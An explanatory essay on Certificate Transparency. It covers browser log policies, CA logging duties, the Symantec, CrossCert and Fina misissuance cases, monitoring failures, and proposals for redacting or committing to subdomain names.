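An SCT is only as trustworthy as the log that signed it, so Chrome and Apple each decide which logs to accept. After an operator applies, Chrome or Apple monitors the log for a trial period. An accepted log becomes "qualified", then "usable" some weeks later, when CAs can safely rely on it. A log that stops taking entries is "read-only", and one that is out of service is "retired".

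Apple requires a log to be up 99% of the time, as measured by Apple, and to show every reader the same tree. The log must also accept certificates from every root in Apple's store, so a CA that runs a log can't shut out its competitors. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* requires new operators to state that they are organisationally independent of all existing ones, and to tell Google if that changes. Otherwise, one company could meet the condition about different operators by running two logs under different names.

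The wait between "qualified" and "usable" depends on how old a log list can get before a device stops enforcing the logging rule. Apple's wait is at least 74 days. By then, any Apple device whose list lacks the log has gone more than 60 days without an update and no longer enforces the rule. Chrome uses 70 days for both the wait and the age limit.

CAs have to keep track of both lists, and many do it badly. In *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (agwa.name, 2025), Ayer named 16 CAs that had just issued certificates some or all major browsers would reject. Most had relied on logs that were not yet usable in Chrome or were missing from Apple's list. Google had added its own two new logs 40 days late, after somebody set a 70-day timer instead of a 30-day one. DigiCert's two new logs were missing from Apple's list, and Ayer could not find out why, because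 Apple has no public tracker for log applications. A week after his warning, only five of the 16 CAs had fixed the problem. One reader wrote that a relative's business website, hosted by GoDaddy, was showing security warnings in Safari.

Chrome and Apple respond to a log's failure by retiring the log. When DigiCert announced in 2020 that somebody might have compromised the signing key of one of its logs, Apple (2020) retired the log as of 4 May but continued to count SCTs with earlier dates. Someone who steals a log's key, however, can put any date on an SCT. The rule therefore requires at least one SCT from a log still in service, which the thief would also have to deceive or compromise.

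Entrust's *Chrome Requires CT After April 2018* (2018) describes Chrome's original rule, which required a certificate to have at least one SCT from a Google log and at least one from another operator's log. There were few log operators at the time, and Ristić explains that several of them could have conspired to sign SCTs for a certificate and never publish it. Under Chrome's rule, they would have needed Google's cooperation too. But the rule also meant that no CA could issue a working public certificate unless Google's logs were running. According to Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency Two Years On* (2020), reducing this reliance was a key theme at that year's meeting of log operators, CAs and browser makers. SCT auditing eventually let Chrome drop the Google log requirement for certificates issued from 15 April 2022.

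### A duty on the CA as well

For years, a CA could issue an unlogged certificate without breaking any rule, but the certificate would fail in browsers that checked for logging. Under Google's Certificate Transparency policy, issuing a non-compliant certificate is still neither mis-issuance nor a violation of Chrome's root programme, the set of conditions for staying in its root store. Such certificates were useful to some customers because plenty of software trusts the same CAs and never checks for SCTs.

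Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) added a separate duty. Since 15 June 2026, a CA in Chrome's root store must log every precertificate to at least one log that Chrome recognises before it issues the matching certificate. Google only recommends logging the final certificate. The two documents fit together if the number of SCTs in a certificate and the logging of its precertificate are treated as separate matters:

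| What the CA does | Does the certificate work in Chrome? | Does the CA breach the root policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Logs the precertificate and embeds enough SCTs | Yes | No |
| Logs the precertificate to one log but embeds too few SCTs | No | No |
| Issues the certificate without logging the precertificate | No | Yes, since 15 June 2026 |

The new clause doesn't fit perfectly with the older sentence, which, taken literally, also excuses a completely unlogged certificate. The clause mentions only precertificates, so a CA that never made one could argue that it had nothing to log. DigiCert instead announced that it would log every public certificate from 1 June 2026, and it removed the settings that let customers opt out. It also told them that Google required the logging of final certificates, which is more than the policy requires.

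The change requires CAs to explain unlogged certificates publicly. A CA that breaches the root policy must report the incident on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, and risks restrictions or removal from the root store. This applies to even a small lapse. A member of Let's Encrypt's staff, posting as aaron (2026), reported that its policy documents lacked a required statement of adherence to Chrome's rules. Ayer, by contrast, had expected never to learn what went wrong at the 16 CAs, because certificates with unusable SCTs broke no policy. But at least one CA did report on Bugzilla that it had relied on a log that was qualified but not yet usable, after which some customers' sites failed in Chrome.

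An intruder who controls a CA's machines can ignore the root policy, so Chrome's refusal of unlogged certificates remains the defence against another DigiNotar. The policy's new logging requirement covers honest CAs that issue certificates for software that doesn't check SCTs. Domain owners can now expect those certificates to appear in the logs too.

### Ending trust in future certificates only

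Removing DigiNotar from browsers also cut off its legitimate customers, and doing the same to a CA of Comodo's size would have broken a large part of the web. SCTs made a gentler sanction possible, called a phase-out in the root policy.

To phase out a CA's root, Google sets a cutoff date. Chrome accepts certificates logged up to that date until they expire, and refuses those logged later. It relies on the dates in the SCTs because logs write them, whereas the CA writes the start date in the certificate. If the cutoff is 1 October, a 90-day certificate logged on 20 September works until 19 December, so its owner has weeks to find another CA. Chrome refuses a certificate logged on 2 October. The CA could write 20 September as its start date, but an honest log would not sign an SCT with a false date. Once all the earlier certificates have expired or been revoked, Google removes the root.

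A phase-out does not deal with false certificates that an intruder logged before the cutoff date. The CA has to revoke those one by one, which is easier than it was for DigiNotar because the certificates are in the logs.

Google also uses phase-outs for routine maintenance. A CA that replaces an old root with a new one gets 90 days to move its customers over. A CA whose root also serves purposes other than websites, such as secure email, faces a phase-out 90 days after Google detects the violation. Firmaprofesional (2026), a Spanish CA, reported that Chrome had notified it of this violation on 10 July. If Google counts from that notice, the phase-out date is 8 October 2026.

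### The objection to so much power in so few hands

The system depends on decisions by Google and Apple. Google states that it may remove a log from Chrome "at any time, and for any reason", and Apple can reject or retire any log at its discretion. Firefox and Edge take their lists of logs from Chrome, so a log that Google refuses is of little use to a CA. Google also runs its own logs and CA, so it sets the conditions for its competitors in both businesses.

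Chrome's power over CAs also extends well beyond logging. Root policy 1.8 limits each CA to two roots from September 2027 and requires automated issuance. A CA in Chrome's store may not extend Chrome's trust to another organisation's CA without approval. In August 2026 SECOM (2026), a Japanese CA, reported that Chrome considered it to have broken this rule by signing a certificate that brought another organisation's authorities under its root. Governments are not exempt. According to Chromium's documentation, the older CAs that rarely meet modern security standards are mostly government-run, and their new certificates fail in Chrome unless they are logged.

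Only browser makers could have made certificate authorities (CAs) log. A CA that logged voluntarily bore the cost alone and could lose customers who wanted secrecy to a competitor. Website owners had little leverage, because choosing a CA that logged did not make the others do so. Hicks argues more generally that publishing information does not hold anyone to account unless somebody outside the system can act on it. Browser makers could act because a public certificate is useful only if their software accepts it, and they did not have to wait for legislation in each country where a CA operates.

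Google has listened to the CAs it governs. According to slides the Chrome Root Program (2025) presented to an industry forum, 19 CAs sent 98 comments on a draft of version 1.6, and eight sent another 21 after Google revised it. Google's *Moving Forward, Together* says that feedback from CAs, along with public data, led it to raise a planned limit on the life of a root from 7 years to 15. Apple has also been something of a counterweight to Google. It required SCTs from different operators a year before Chrome adopted the same condition in place of its rule requiring an SCT from a Google log.

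The reply is convincing about the need for compulsion, but it doesn't justify all of the companies' discretion. Neither company needed the right to drop a log without giving a reason in order to make CAs publish their certificates. Apple could run a public tracker for log applications, as Chrome does, with very little effort. Consultation is also a weak check, since the CAs that commented on Google's draft were already in its root store and had good reason to stay on good terms with it. Outsiders can at least check some of the gatekeepers' work. Ayer noticed Google's 40-day delay without Google's help because Chrome's log list and tracker are public, but he could not do the same for Apple.

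## What the logs exposed, and what went unread

Chrome penalised Symantec in 2016 because Google had found an unauthorised precertificate for google.com in the logs the year before. A Symantec CA operating under the Thawte brand had signed the EV precertificate, which covered google.com and www.google.com, on 14 September 2015 at about 19:20 GMT, without a request from Google. Chrome already required logging for EV certificates, so the precertificate was in logs run by Google and DigiCert. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015), in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, announced the discovery four days later. Symantec had told Google that the precertificate came from an internal test. It was valid for one day, and Google had no reason to think any user was at risk, but Chrome still blocked its public key.

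Detection rarely works this well. The entry was in the logs because Chrome required it, and Google, which owned the domain name, was reading them. Google also made Chrome, so Symantec had to answer its questions.

### Symantec's count of its own mistakes

Symantec fired an undisclosed number of employees, according to Boing Boing. It also published a report listing 23 test certificates that its staff had made without telling the domains' owners, five organisations that included Google and the browser maker Opera. Sleevi (2015) wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google then found several more questionable certificates using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". Google passed them to the other root stores on 6 October. Six days later Symantec announced that a second audit had found another 164 certificates for 76 domains and 2,458 for domain names that nobody had ever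 registered.

These figures kept changing. When *Symantec Test Cert Misissuance Incident* (Wilson, 2015) opened a public discussion for Mozilla on 13 October, the number of certificates for unregistered names was 3,073. By the next day it was 2,548, and Google's 2,458 may be the same number with two digits swapped. Rob Stradling of Comodo counted 184 certificates in the other list instead of 164.

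Stradling also checked Symantec's claim that the test certificates had never left its secure labs. He looked up their serial numbers in crt.sh, a public search page for the logs, and in old records from a web crawler. One certificate was in use in June 2011 on a server belonging to Akamai, which delivers web content for other companies. Another was in use on a public website in January 2013. Neither was in any log until Stradling submitted them that day. Symantec replied two weeks later that both had been properly issued. If so, it had wrongly included them in its list of mistakes, and after six weeks of investigation it still could not reliably identify its own bad certificates.

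Every CA had to review a random 3% of its certificates each quarter, and another participant, Charles Reiss, asked whether any of the bad ones had come up in Symantec's self-audits. Nobody answered him. If all 164 certificates had been in the pool and the samples had been random, about five should have come up, and the chance of missing every one would have been 0.97^164, or about 0.7%. So unless many of them were older than the rule, either Symantec left test certificates out of the pool or its reviewers looked at some and saw nothing wrong.

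Google ordered Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, and Sleevi thought that logging ordinary certificates might have exposed the problem sooner. Google also wanted Symantec to explain why its audit had missed certificates that Google found in minutes, and expected an outside auditor to check whether employees could have obtained the private keys. Mozilla made the same logging demand, though Firefox did not yet check for SCTs.

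### Certificates with "test" in them

On 19 January 2017 Ayer reported about 270 suspicious certificates from several CAs. He had found them with a simple search of the logs for "test" or "example" in the fields that identify the holder. A few were for example.com, and Symantec's CAs had signed those on 14 July 2016, according to a bug report at Mozilla.

Medin (2017), in *Symantec Response T*, reported that Symantec had traced 127 of the certificates to its own CAs and found that CrossCert, a Korean partner, had issued all of them. CrossCert was a registration authority, an outside company that checks applicants and approves certificates in a CA's name. Symantec's software flagged the requests as intended, but CrossCert's managers told staff to override the flags because they wanted the certificates for testing. Medin explained that Symantec did not notice the overrides because most flags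 were false alarms that staff cleared every day.

Of the 127 certificates, 31 were still valid. CrossCert had issued the oldest of these on 28 December and the newest on 18 January, the day before Ayer's post. The example.com certificates had existed for 189 days by then. All 127 dated from before June 2012 or after June 2016. By the later period, Chrome was already rejecting unlogged Symantec certificates, so Google's 2015 penalty probably put much of the 2017 evidence into the logs.

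Ernst & Young's Korean branch gave CrossCert a clean audit report for the year to 30 June 2016. The test certificates fell outside that period, so the auditors could not have seen them. Symantec then learned that the auditors had cut the number of CAs they sampled, for budget reasons, without mentioning it in their report. When Sleevi asked whether Symantec had ever sampled its partners' work itself, Gervase Markham of Mozilla replied that he had already asked what checks there were and had been told they were the audits.

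Symantec stopped CrossCert from issuing certificates on the day of Ayer's post, revoked the 31 certificates the next day, and later decided to end the partner programme. But it refused to revoke every certificate its partners had approved. Medin argued that doing so would disrupt customers and that there was no evidence of problems with the certificates from the other three partners. Symantec was rechecking all of them instead. Sleevi replied by asking whether Symantec believed it could ignore industry rules it disagreed with.

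By then Google had stopped believing Symantec's figures. In March 2017 the Chrome team said in its proposal to withdraw trust that the initial set of 127 certificates had grown to at least 30,000, issued over several years. The number had risen with each round of questions to Symantec. The 30,000 probably covers certificates that Symantec's partners had approved without proper supervision, most of them for the websites' rightful owners.

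Chrome could not drop Symantec all at once. In January 2015 Symantec had issued more than 30% of valid certificates. Firefox's measurements attributed 42% of certificate checks to Symantec certificates, though the Chrome team thought this overstated the impact because it gave extra weight to busy sites. A sudden removal would also have caused so many warnings that people would have learned to click through them. The team proposed gradually shortening the maximum lifetime of existing Symantec certificates, from 33 months in Chrome 59 to nine months in Chrome 64. New certificates would also be limited to nine months, and Symantec would lose EV status for at least a year.

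One website owner objected that Google was hurting 30,000 innocent bystanders over certificates that would probably never harm anyone. Another participant answered that once a CA has proved untrustworthy, nobody can rely on anything it has signed. Both had a point, and the final plan tried to accommodate them. According to Qualys' *Google and Mozilla are Deprecating Existing Symantec Certificates* (2017), the first proposal looked likely to paralyse Symantec's certificate business. After about six months of negotiation, Symantec agreed to let DigiCert run the business, and Google relaxed the schedule in return. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) announced the result.

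According to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, Chrome 66 rejected Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016, and Chrome 70 rejected the rest. Mozilla planned to do the same in Firefox, with target dates of 17 April and 23 October 2018. The 2016 cutoff was probably chosen because Symantec had to log every certificate it issued from that date. Anyone could search those certificates, but had to rely on Symantec's own account of the older ones.

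### Logs, auditors and browser pressure

The discoveries in the Symantec case came from quite different sources:

| Discovery | Made by | How |
|---|---|---|
| Precertificate for google.com, September 2015 | Google | Reading the logs |
| 23 test certificates | Symantec | Internal review after Google's find |
| Several more, by 6 October 2015 | Google | Searching the logs |
| 164 certificates, and about 2,500 for unregistered names | Symantec | Second internal audit |
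| Staff with unauthorised power to issue certificates | Symantec and its auditors | Security review, audits |
| 127 test certificates, January 2017 | Ayer | Searching the logs |
| At least 30,000 badly supervised certificates | Chrome team | Questioning Symantec |

Outsiders started with a few facts from the logs that Symantec could not dispute, and each time Symantec's own account understated the problem. But the large numbers came from questioning Symantec, which answered because Chrome and Firefox could stop accepting its certificates. The logs could not have produced the figure of 30,000 because, according to Mozilla, nothing in a certificate showed whether Symantec or a partner such as CrossCert had issued it.

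Auditors did find problems that no log contains. Mozilla lists a few from Symantec's audits, such as missing records of physical security and unauthorised employees who could issue certificates, a problem that Symantec did not finish fixing until June 2016. The audits also mentioned six more test certificates from around March 2016, which Mozilla did not think Symantec had disclosed. The worst problem was with Symantec's partners, but Mozilla noted that none of the audits raised any concern about the status of the partners' own audits.

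The Chrome team's proposal called the failures "trivially identifiable" from what was public or what Symantec had shared. Ayer's search for "test" was also easy. Anyone could have run it months earlier, including Symantec, which at the time offered its customers a log-monitoring service.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 and recorded them in the logs. Cloudflare, which runs network services for much of the web, uses that address for a public DNS resolver, which looks up the network locations of websites. The DigiNotar attackers had most likely corrupted this lookup step. A device that encrypts its lookups has to connect to the resolver before it can look up any name, so the resolver's certificate contains the address itself.

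Anyone with one of Fina's certificates, its private key and a way to divert traffic could have impersonated Cloudflare's resolver to any device that trusted Fina. They could then have read every lookup and sent people to false addresses.

Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives the issue and revocation times of all twelve. Fina revoked five of them within 33 minutes. The other seven lasted longer:

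| Valid from | Revoked | Time in between |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | 6 November 2024 | 42 days |
| 4 October 2024 | 6 November 2024 | 33 days |
| 15 October 2024 | 6 November 2024 | 22 days |
| 24 May 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 102 days |
| 28 June 2025 | 18 July 2025 | 19 days |
| 18 July 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 48 days |
| 26 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 9 days |

At least one of these certificates was unrevoked on about 144 days in total. Fina had revoked nine of the twelve before any outsider complained, which may only mean that a tester was tidying up. The certificates named a made-up company, TEST D.D., and mostly listed unregistered domain names. Fina explained that staff had entered the wrong addresses during internal tests and that "as such they were published" in the logs. Cloudflare replied that the error was signing certificates for an address Fina did not control,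 with the keys it used for real customers, and that publishing them was not an error.

The first public notice was a post on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025, 561 days after the first certificate. Cloudflare missed it. Someone then sent Cloudflare two reports through its programme for reporting security flaws, and staff misjudged both. On 3 September, Zhang (2025) pointed out in *Incident Report*, a message to Mozilla's public policy list, that three of the certificates were still valid. Cloudflare answered 34 minutes later. About ten and a half hours after Zhang's message, Microsoft told Cloudflare that it was blocking the certificates, and by the next morning Fina had revoked them.

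Once people started looking at Fina's entries in the public logs, they quickly found more problems that had already been recorded there. Ayer reported that Christopher Kunz had found a certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle. A participant called Wayne ran a quick search and found Fina certificates for private network addresses and for names with spaces in them, which cannot be valid domain names. He did not compile a full list because it would have taken too long.

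Fina's certificates worked on Windows because Microsoft had Fina in its root store. Fina was also on an official European Union list of approved providers, but Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla had never trusted it by default. Unmitigated Risk (2025), a blog on certificate policy, reports only about 201 unexpired Fina certificates. So a tiny CA that most root stores excluded could still endanger users of Microsoft Edge and other software that relies on the Windows list.

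This also explains why Chrome's rule gave Fina no reason to log its certificates. Chrome would have refused them with or without SCTs, and most software for encrypted lookups does not check for logging. Fina logged them anyway. If it had not, probably nobody would have found them. Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one".

### Why Cloudflare's alerts did not work

Cloudflare runs logs and a monitoring service that tells customers about new certificates for their domains. It gave three reasons for missing Fina's certificates. Its monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to an IP address instead of a domain name. Cloudflare also has so many names and certificates that its staff could not review the alerts by hand, and it had not built good enough filters. And because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its own domains.

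CrossCert's case was similar. Symantec's software raised the right flags, but so many others were false that clearing flags had become routine. A company that orders thousands of certificates a month can't learn much from an alert that a new certificate exists. It needs to compare each log entry with its own list of orders and see only the entries that don't match.

Cloudflare promised better alerts and escalation, a new procedure for handling outside reports, and work on getting encrypted-lookup software to check that certificates are logged. It had relied on crt.sh during the investigation and wanted its own tools, so it announced a search page for its data. On 26 September, three weeks after the incident, it launched a public dashboard of certificate activity. Cloudflare checked all certificates issued for its names and by 3 September had found no other unauthorised ones.

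Nobody can rule out that someone used Fina's certificates. Fina told Cloudflare that the private keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare found no sign in historical routing records that anyone had diverted traffic for 1.1.1.1, but it would probably not have seen an attacker on the path between a user and the resolver. DigiNotar's google.com certificate, which was in no public log, was discovered after 49 days because the attackers used it on a large scale. Fina's certificates were in the logs but took more than ten times as long to be discovered, probably because nobody ever used them.

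Unmitigated Risk also blames Fina's auditors, arguing that over enough audits one of these certificates should have come up unless Fina was hiding them. This is a bit harsh, because a random 3% sample (six of 201 certificates) has only about a 31% chance (1 − 0.97^12) of including any of the twelve. But Fina had also issued other faulty certificates, so the chance of seeing at least one bad certificate was higher. The blog also points out that Let's Encrypt's certificates for network addresses last about six days and Google's at most ten, while Fina's were valid for a year. A six-day limit would have made each certificate harmless within a week, even if nobody was reading the logs.

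### Can an owner check that an alert service is complete?

Reading the logs directly means continuously downloading every new entry from every log. Few website owners do this. They subscribe instead to a service such as Cert Spotter, and Dahlberg and Pulls (2017) point out in *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* that this brings back the blind trust the logs were meant to remove. If the service misses or hides an entry, the owner receives nothing, just as when there is nothing to report. Cloudflare's monitor failed this way with certificates for network addresses. Owners could subscribe to several services, but that gets tedious and there are few to choose from.

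Dahlberg and Pulls designed a way for an owner to check that nothing is missing. Every time a log signs a new tree head, it also builds a small extra Merkle tree of the certificates added since the last one and includes that tree's root in what it signs. The extra tree sorts the certificates by domain name spelled backwards. Suppose a batch contains four names:

```
1.  gro.elpmaxe        (example.org)
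2.  moc.elpmaxe        (example.com)
3.  moc.elpmaxe.bus    (sub.example.com)
4.  ten.elpmaxe        (example.net)
```

The owner of example.info wants to know whether the batch contains a certificate for that name or anything under it. Spelled backwards, all such names begin with "ofni.elpmaxe", so they would have to come between entries 3 and 4. The alert service sends those two entries and the hashes that lead from them to the signed root. The owner recomputes the root and checks that the two entries are next to each other, which shows that there is nothing between them. To hide a certificate, the service would need the log to sign a false tree, and anyone who downloads the batch can detect that.

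Spelling the names backwards keeps a domain and all its subdomains together, so one proof covers them all. An owner would receive only about 24 Kb of proofs per log per day, and Dahlberg and Pulls estimated that one processor core with a fast connection could serve 288 million owners of domains in one of Google's logs. Their working version took fewer than 400 lines of code.

But the scheme needs logs that follow the second version of the specification, and Dahlberg and Pulls knew of none. The scheme also would not have helped Cloudflare, because it proves that an answer is complete for the names an owner asks about, and Cloudflare had not set up its alerts to ask about 1.1.1.1. It would have been somewhat useful to a small company with one domain, for which an unexpected certificate stands out immediately.

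### What detection needs

The outcome of each case depended on whether the log was complete, whether some reader could recognise a wrong entry, and whether anyone could punish the CA.

| Case | Why the entry was in the logs | Who recognised it, and when | Who could punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| google.com, 2015 | Chrome's EV rule | Google, as owner, within 4 days | Browser makers |
| CrossCert, from mid-2016 | Chrome's penalty against Symantec | Ayer, after 1 to 189 days | Browser makers |
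| Fina, 2024–25 | Fina's own choice | Outsiders, 561 days after the first | Microsoft |

**A complete log.** Chrome requires logging only from the CAs in its root store, and Fina was not one of them. Software that trusts a CA Chrome does not trust, and does not check for SCTs itself, still depends on that CA to log voluntarily. Cloudflare therefore advised every root store that includes Fina to require logging from all its CAs.

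Some errors are visible to anyone. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues, 2018) measured one of them: embedded signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) whose signatures did not match the certificate. It examined certificates from about a year of traffic at the University of California, Berkeley, and from a scan based on some 423 million domain names. Among tens of millions of certificates, it found 16 with this fault, from four CAs. Twelve were GlobalSign's. In another, from the Hungarian CA NetLock, the precertificate and the final certificate contained different domain names and different issuers. NetLock revoked the certificate but never explained the cause.

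A program can find a mismatched signature or a name with a space in it, and a search for "test" takes minutes. Neither would have found DigiNotar's google.com certificate, which had a real domain name and no obvious formatting errors. Only somebody who knows what Google ordered can tell that such a certificate is false, so we can learn little from a low rate of visible faults about how many certificates went to the wrong people. Strangers also read the logs, and Scheitle and colleagues found that they began probing newly logged names within minutes. Unmitigated Risk adds that an attacker could search the logs for careless CAs and choose one to break into.

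Published records are more likely to lead to consequences when someone can punish what they reveal. Hicks cites a study by Ferry and Eckersley of English local authorities, which had to publish their data after the government abolished their formal audits. Accountability weakened, partly because the data came with little context. Symantec's log entries led to consequences because Google had people who could question Symantec for months and a browser that could reject its certificates. In Fina's case, only Microsoft had comparable power. It blocked the individual certificates within hours, but Unmitigated Risk criticizes it for taking little part in the industry's oversight of CAs and says it should search the logs automatically for misuse.

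European law could weaken this further. The blog says the EU's revised rules on electronic identity require browsers to recognise website certificates from CAs that member states have approved. Fina is on the approved list. In September 2025 browser makers were still negotiating to keep these certificates separate from the ones that secure ordinary connections. If they fail, they might not be allowed to drop Fina even if they find another set of its bad certificates in the logs.

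## What public logs reveal, and ways to keep names private

The logs that let Ayer search for "test" also let anyone list the names companies give their servers. A certificate lists every domain name it covers, and a name often reveals what the server does. Scheitle and colleagues extracted the names from all certificates logged by 26 April 2018 and counted the labels (the parts between the dots) in front of each registered domain. "www" and "mail" were the most common. "cpanel", which usually marks a page for managing a website, appeared 8.2 million times, and such pages are obvious targets for password guessing. "dev" and "test" appeared about 250,000 times each. If a company orders a certificate for a name like newphone.example.com before the launch, any competitor watching the logs can see it.

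The labels also help attackers guess names that nobody has published. The researchers put common labels in front of registered domains to make 210.7 million candidate names, then looked each one up. Some domains answer to any name, so the researchers also tried a random label for each candidate. They got answers for 80.3 million candidates and 61.5 million random names, which left 18.8 million names that existed. About 17.7 million of these were missing from a large existing list of names. One popular hacking tool comes with 101,000 labels, but only 16 of them appeared in any logged certificate.

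Defenders can use the names too. With simple searches, the researchers found more than 126,000 probable phishing sites imitating five large services. One was paypal.com-account-security.money, where the registered domain is com-account-security.money and "paypal" is only a label in front of it.

### How quickly strangers react to a new name

To find out who acts on new log entries, Scheitle and colleagues obtained certificates for eleven subdomains between 12 and 30 April 2018. The subdomains had random 12-character names that nobody could have guessed, and the researchers published them only through the logs. They ran the server that answered lookups for these names and disregarded the lookups that the CA made before issuing the certificates. They recorded all traffic to the machines behind the names until 15 May.

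| Event | Time after the name was logged |
|---|---|
| First lookup | 73 seconds to just over 3 minutes |
| First web connection, nine of the names | about 1 to 2 hours |
| First web connection, the other two | about 10 and 20 days |

Machines on the networks of Google, Amazon and two hosting companies looked up all eleven names. Google itself may not have been reading the logs, since its public lookup service passes on other people's requests. A division of Spamhaus, which sells information about threats, looked up nine. At least one visitor, a machine at a hosting company known for ignoring complaints, was probably hostile. It tried 30 ports, the numbered entry points for different services. None of the visitors identified themselves as researchers.

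The experiment used only eleven names, but it shows convincingly that programs read the logs and react within minutes. The evidence of bad intent is weaker. Scanners constantly try ordinary internet addresses at random, so some of the traffic may have had nothing to do with the logs. The researchers also gave each name its own address in the newer, far larger IPv6 range, which a scanner could hardly have hit by chance, and only a CA's validation server connected to those addresses. Still, someone who gets a certificate first and sets the password afterwards may have only an hour before the first visitor arrives.

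### The dispute over redaction

Customers who wanted to keep names secret did not necessarily object to logging itself, so CAs proposed redaction. The log would show the registered domain and hide the labels in front of it. Symantec ran a log called Deneb to hide subdomains.

The IETF considered several ways to keep names private. In one draft, Stradling proposed that the CA put redacted names in the precertificate and the full names in the final certificate. Another option was an intermediate authority that could issue certificates only for names under one domain, such as example.com. The CA would log that authority's certificate, and the certificates it issued would not have to be logged.

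On 31 March 2016 Chrome asked for opinions on name redaction. *Policy Discussion* (Sleevi, 2016) gave two reasons for the timing: the next version of the specification was nearly ready, and Symantec's logging deadline was two months away. A parallel message to CAs, *Certificate Transparency and Name Redaction* (Sleevi, 2016), described a "delicate balance". Public certificates can affect everyone, so everyone has an interest in seeing them. Some domain owners wanted to hide their labels, but others wanted all of theirs visible because a hidden label might belong to a certificate they had never ordered.

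Eight weeks later, Sleevi (2016) replied on Chrome's behalf in *Name Redaction* that the existing specification did not support redaction, so redacted certificates would not meet Chrome's policy. Symantec offered redaction to its customers anyway. According to SSLMate, the company behind Cert Spotter, the resulting certificates worked in browsers that didn't check for logging but failed in Chrome. The IETF group moved redaction out of the new specification and into a separate document, partly because of Chrome's concerns.

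Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction*, which lists arguments on both sides, includes probably the best objection to redaction. If the owner of example.com finds a redacted entry for a certificate they didn't request, they need the full certificate to investigate, and the CA may be unable or unwilling to provide it. Supporters replied that CAs using redaction could be required to have a public process for such requests. This would work with an honest, competent CA, but DigiNotar could not have supplied a certificate it had no record of.

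Even with redaction, Google would have noticed the 2015 precertificate, because the registered domain, google.com, would have stayed readable. Redaction would have done more harm to companies with many subdomains, which need the full name to tell an expected certificate from a false one. It would also have made phishing harder to spot. The entry for the false PayPal site, for example, would have shown only com-account-security.money.

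In January 2017, *CT Domain Label Redaction* (Stradling and Messeri, 2017) suggested making redaction work with the old specification too, because Chrome would almost certainly require logging before the new one was in wide use. That March, *CT Enforcement logic on Chrome* (Bowen, 2017) proposed letting a domain owner tell browsers not to expect logging for its subdomains if the owner used a CA restricted to those names. Chrome's general logging requirement took effect in 2018 without redaction.

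### What owners can still do

The simplest way to keep a name out of the logs is to use a wildcard certificate. A certificate for \*.example.com covers topsecret.example.com without revealing "topsecret". The asterisk stands for only one label, so the certificate does not cover db.topsecret.example.com. The certificate also covers every other name at that level, so anyone who steals the private key from one server can impersonate all of them.

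A company can also run a private CA, which only its own devices trust. Browsers don't require proof of logging from a private CA, and Google's root policy doesn't apply to it. In *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017), Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues warn that the company must install the CA's root on every device, and that an intruder who takes over the CA could read all the devices' traffic. DigiCert will run a private CA for its customers. It also sells certificates under X9, a scheme independent of the browser makers, for organisations that need to communicate with each other.

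As a third option, Apple lets administrators of company iPhones and Macs switch off the logging check for particular domains or public keys, though not for a whole ending such as .com. The setting works only on devices the company manages, so a customer's phone would still reject an unlogged certificate. On the managed devices, a false certificate for an exempted domain would not need proof of logging either.

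Google's June 2026 logging requirement made this exemption less useful. An administrator can still tell a device to accept an unlogged certificate, but CAs in Chrome's root store may no longer issue one. Certificates that DigiCert kept out of the logs before 1 June are unaffected until they expire.

### Why hashing a name does not hide it

An early IETF draft by Stradling would have replaced each hidden label with its hash. Owners could recognise their own entries by hashing the labels they knew, but an attacker could also hash a list of likely labels and find any that match, such as "payroll". The list needn't be long, since the ten most common labels account for 99% of all label occurrences in the names that Scheitle and colleagues collected.

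Hashing doesn't protect short invented labels either. There are 36^8, or about 2.8 trillion, eight-character labels made of lower-case letters and digits. At a billion hashes a second, which one modern graphics card can exceed, trying them all takes about 47 minutes.

A commitment solves this by adding a long random number, the salt. To commit to a message m:

1. Choose a random 256-bit salt r and keep it secret.
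2. Publish C = SHA-256(m || r).
3. To open the commitment later, reveal m and r. Anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with C.

An attacker who guesses "payroll" correctly still can't confirm it without also guessing r, which has 2^256 possible values. The commitment is also binding, because opening C as a different message would require finding two inputs with the same hash. Stradling's draft mentions a similar alternative by Ayer, which would put the salt in the final certificate but not in the precertificate.

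If a commitment C is in a public log, an outsider can verify that the committed data existed by a certain date and that whatever the holder reveals later is the same data. The outsider can't tell whether the data was true. They also have to trust the holder to keep the salt r and to open the commitment when asked, because without r nobody can prove what C contains.

Someone with unlimited computing power could in theory break a salted hash. Even they could not recover the message m from a Pedersen commitment, C = g^m · h^r with public numbers g and h, because for every possible m some r gives the same C. However, the commitment is binding only because nobody can currently calculate how g and h are related. Someone who did could open one C as two different messages. A permanent log of secrets therefore means choosing between the risk that somebody eventually reads the entries and the risk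 that their author eventually falsifies them.

### Logging a subdomain without naming it

Eskandarian and colleagues applied commitments to certificates. Suppose the owner of example.com wants a certificate for secret.example.com:

1. The owner chooses a salt r, computes a commitment C to "secret", and sends the name, C and r to the CA.
2. The CA checks that C is correct and sends the log a precertificate that contains "example.com" and C.
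3. The log records the entry and returns an SCT that covers C.
4. The CA issues the final certificate, which contains "secret", r and the SCT.
5. A visitor's browser recomputes the commitment from "secret" and r, and compares it with the C in the SCT.

Outsiders can see that someone obtained a certificate under example.com, but not the label. A dishonest CA can't reuse the SCT for another subdomain, because the commitment can only be opened to "secret". The CA and everyone who visits the site still learn the name.

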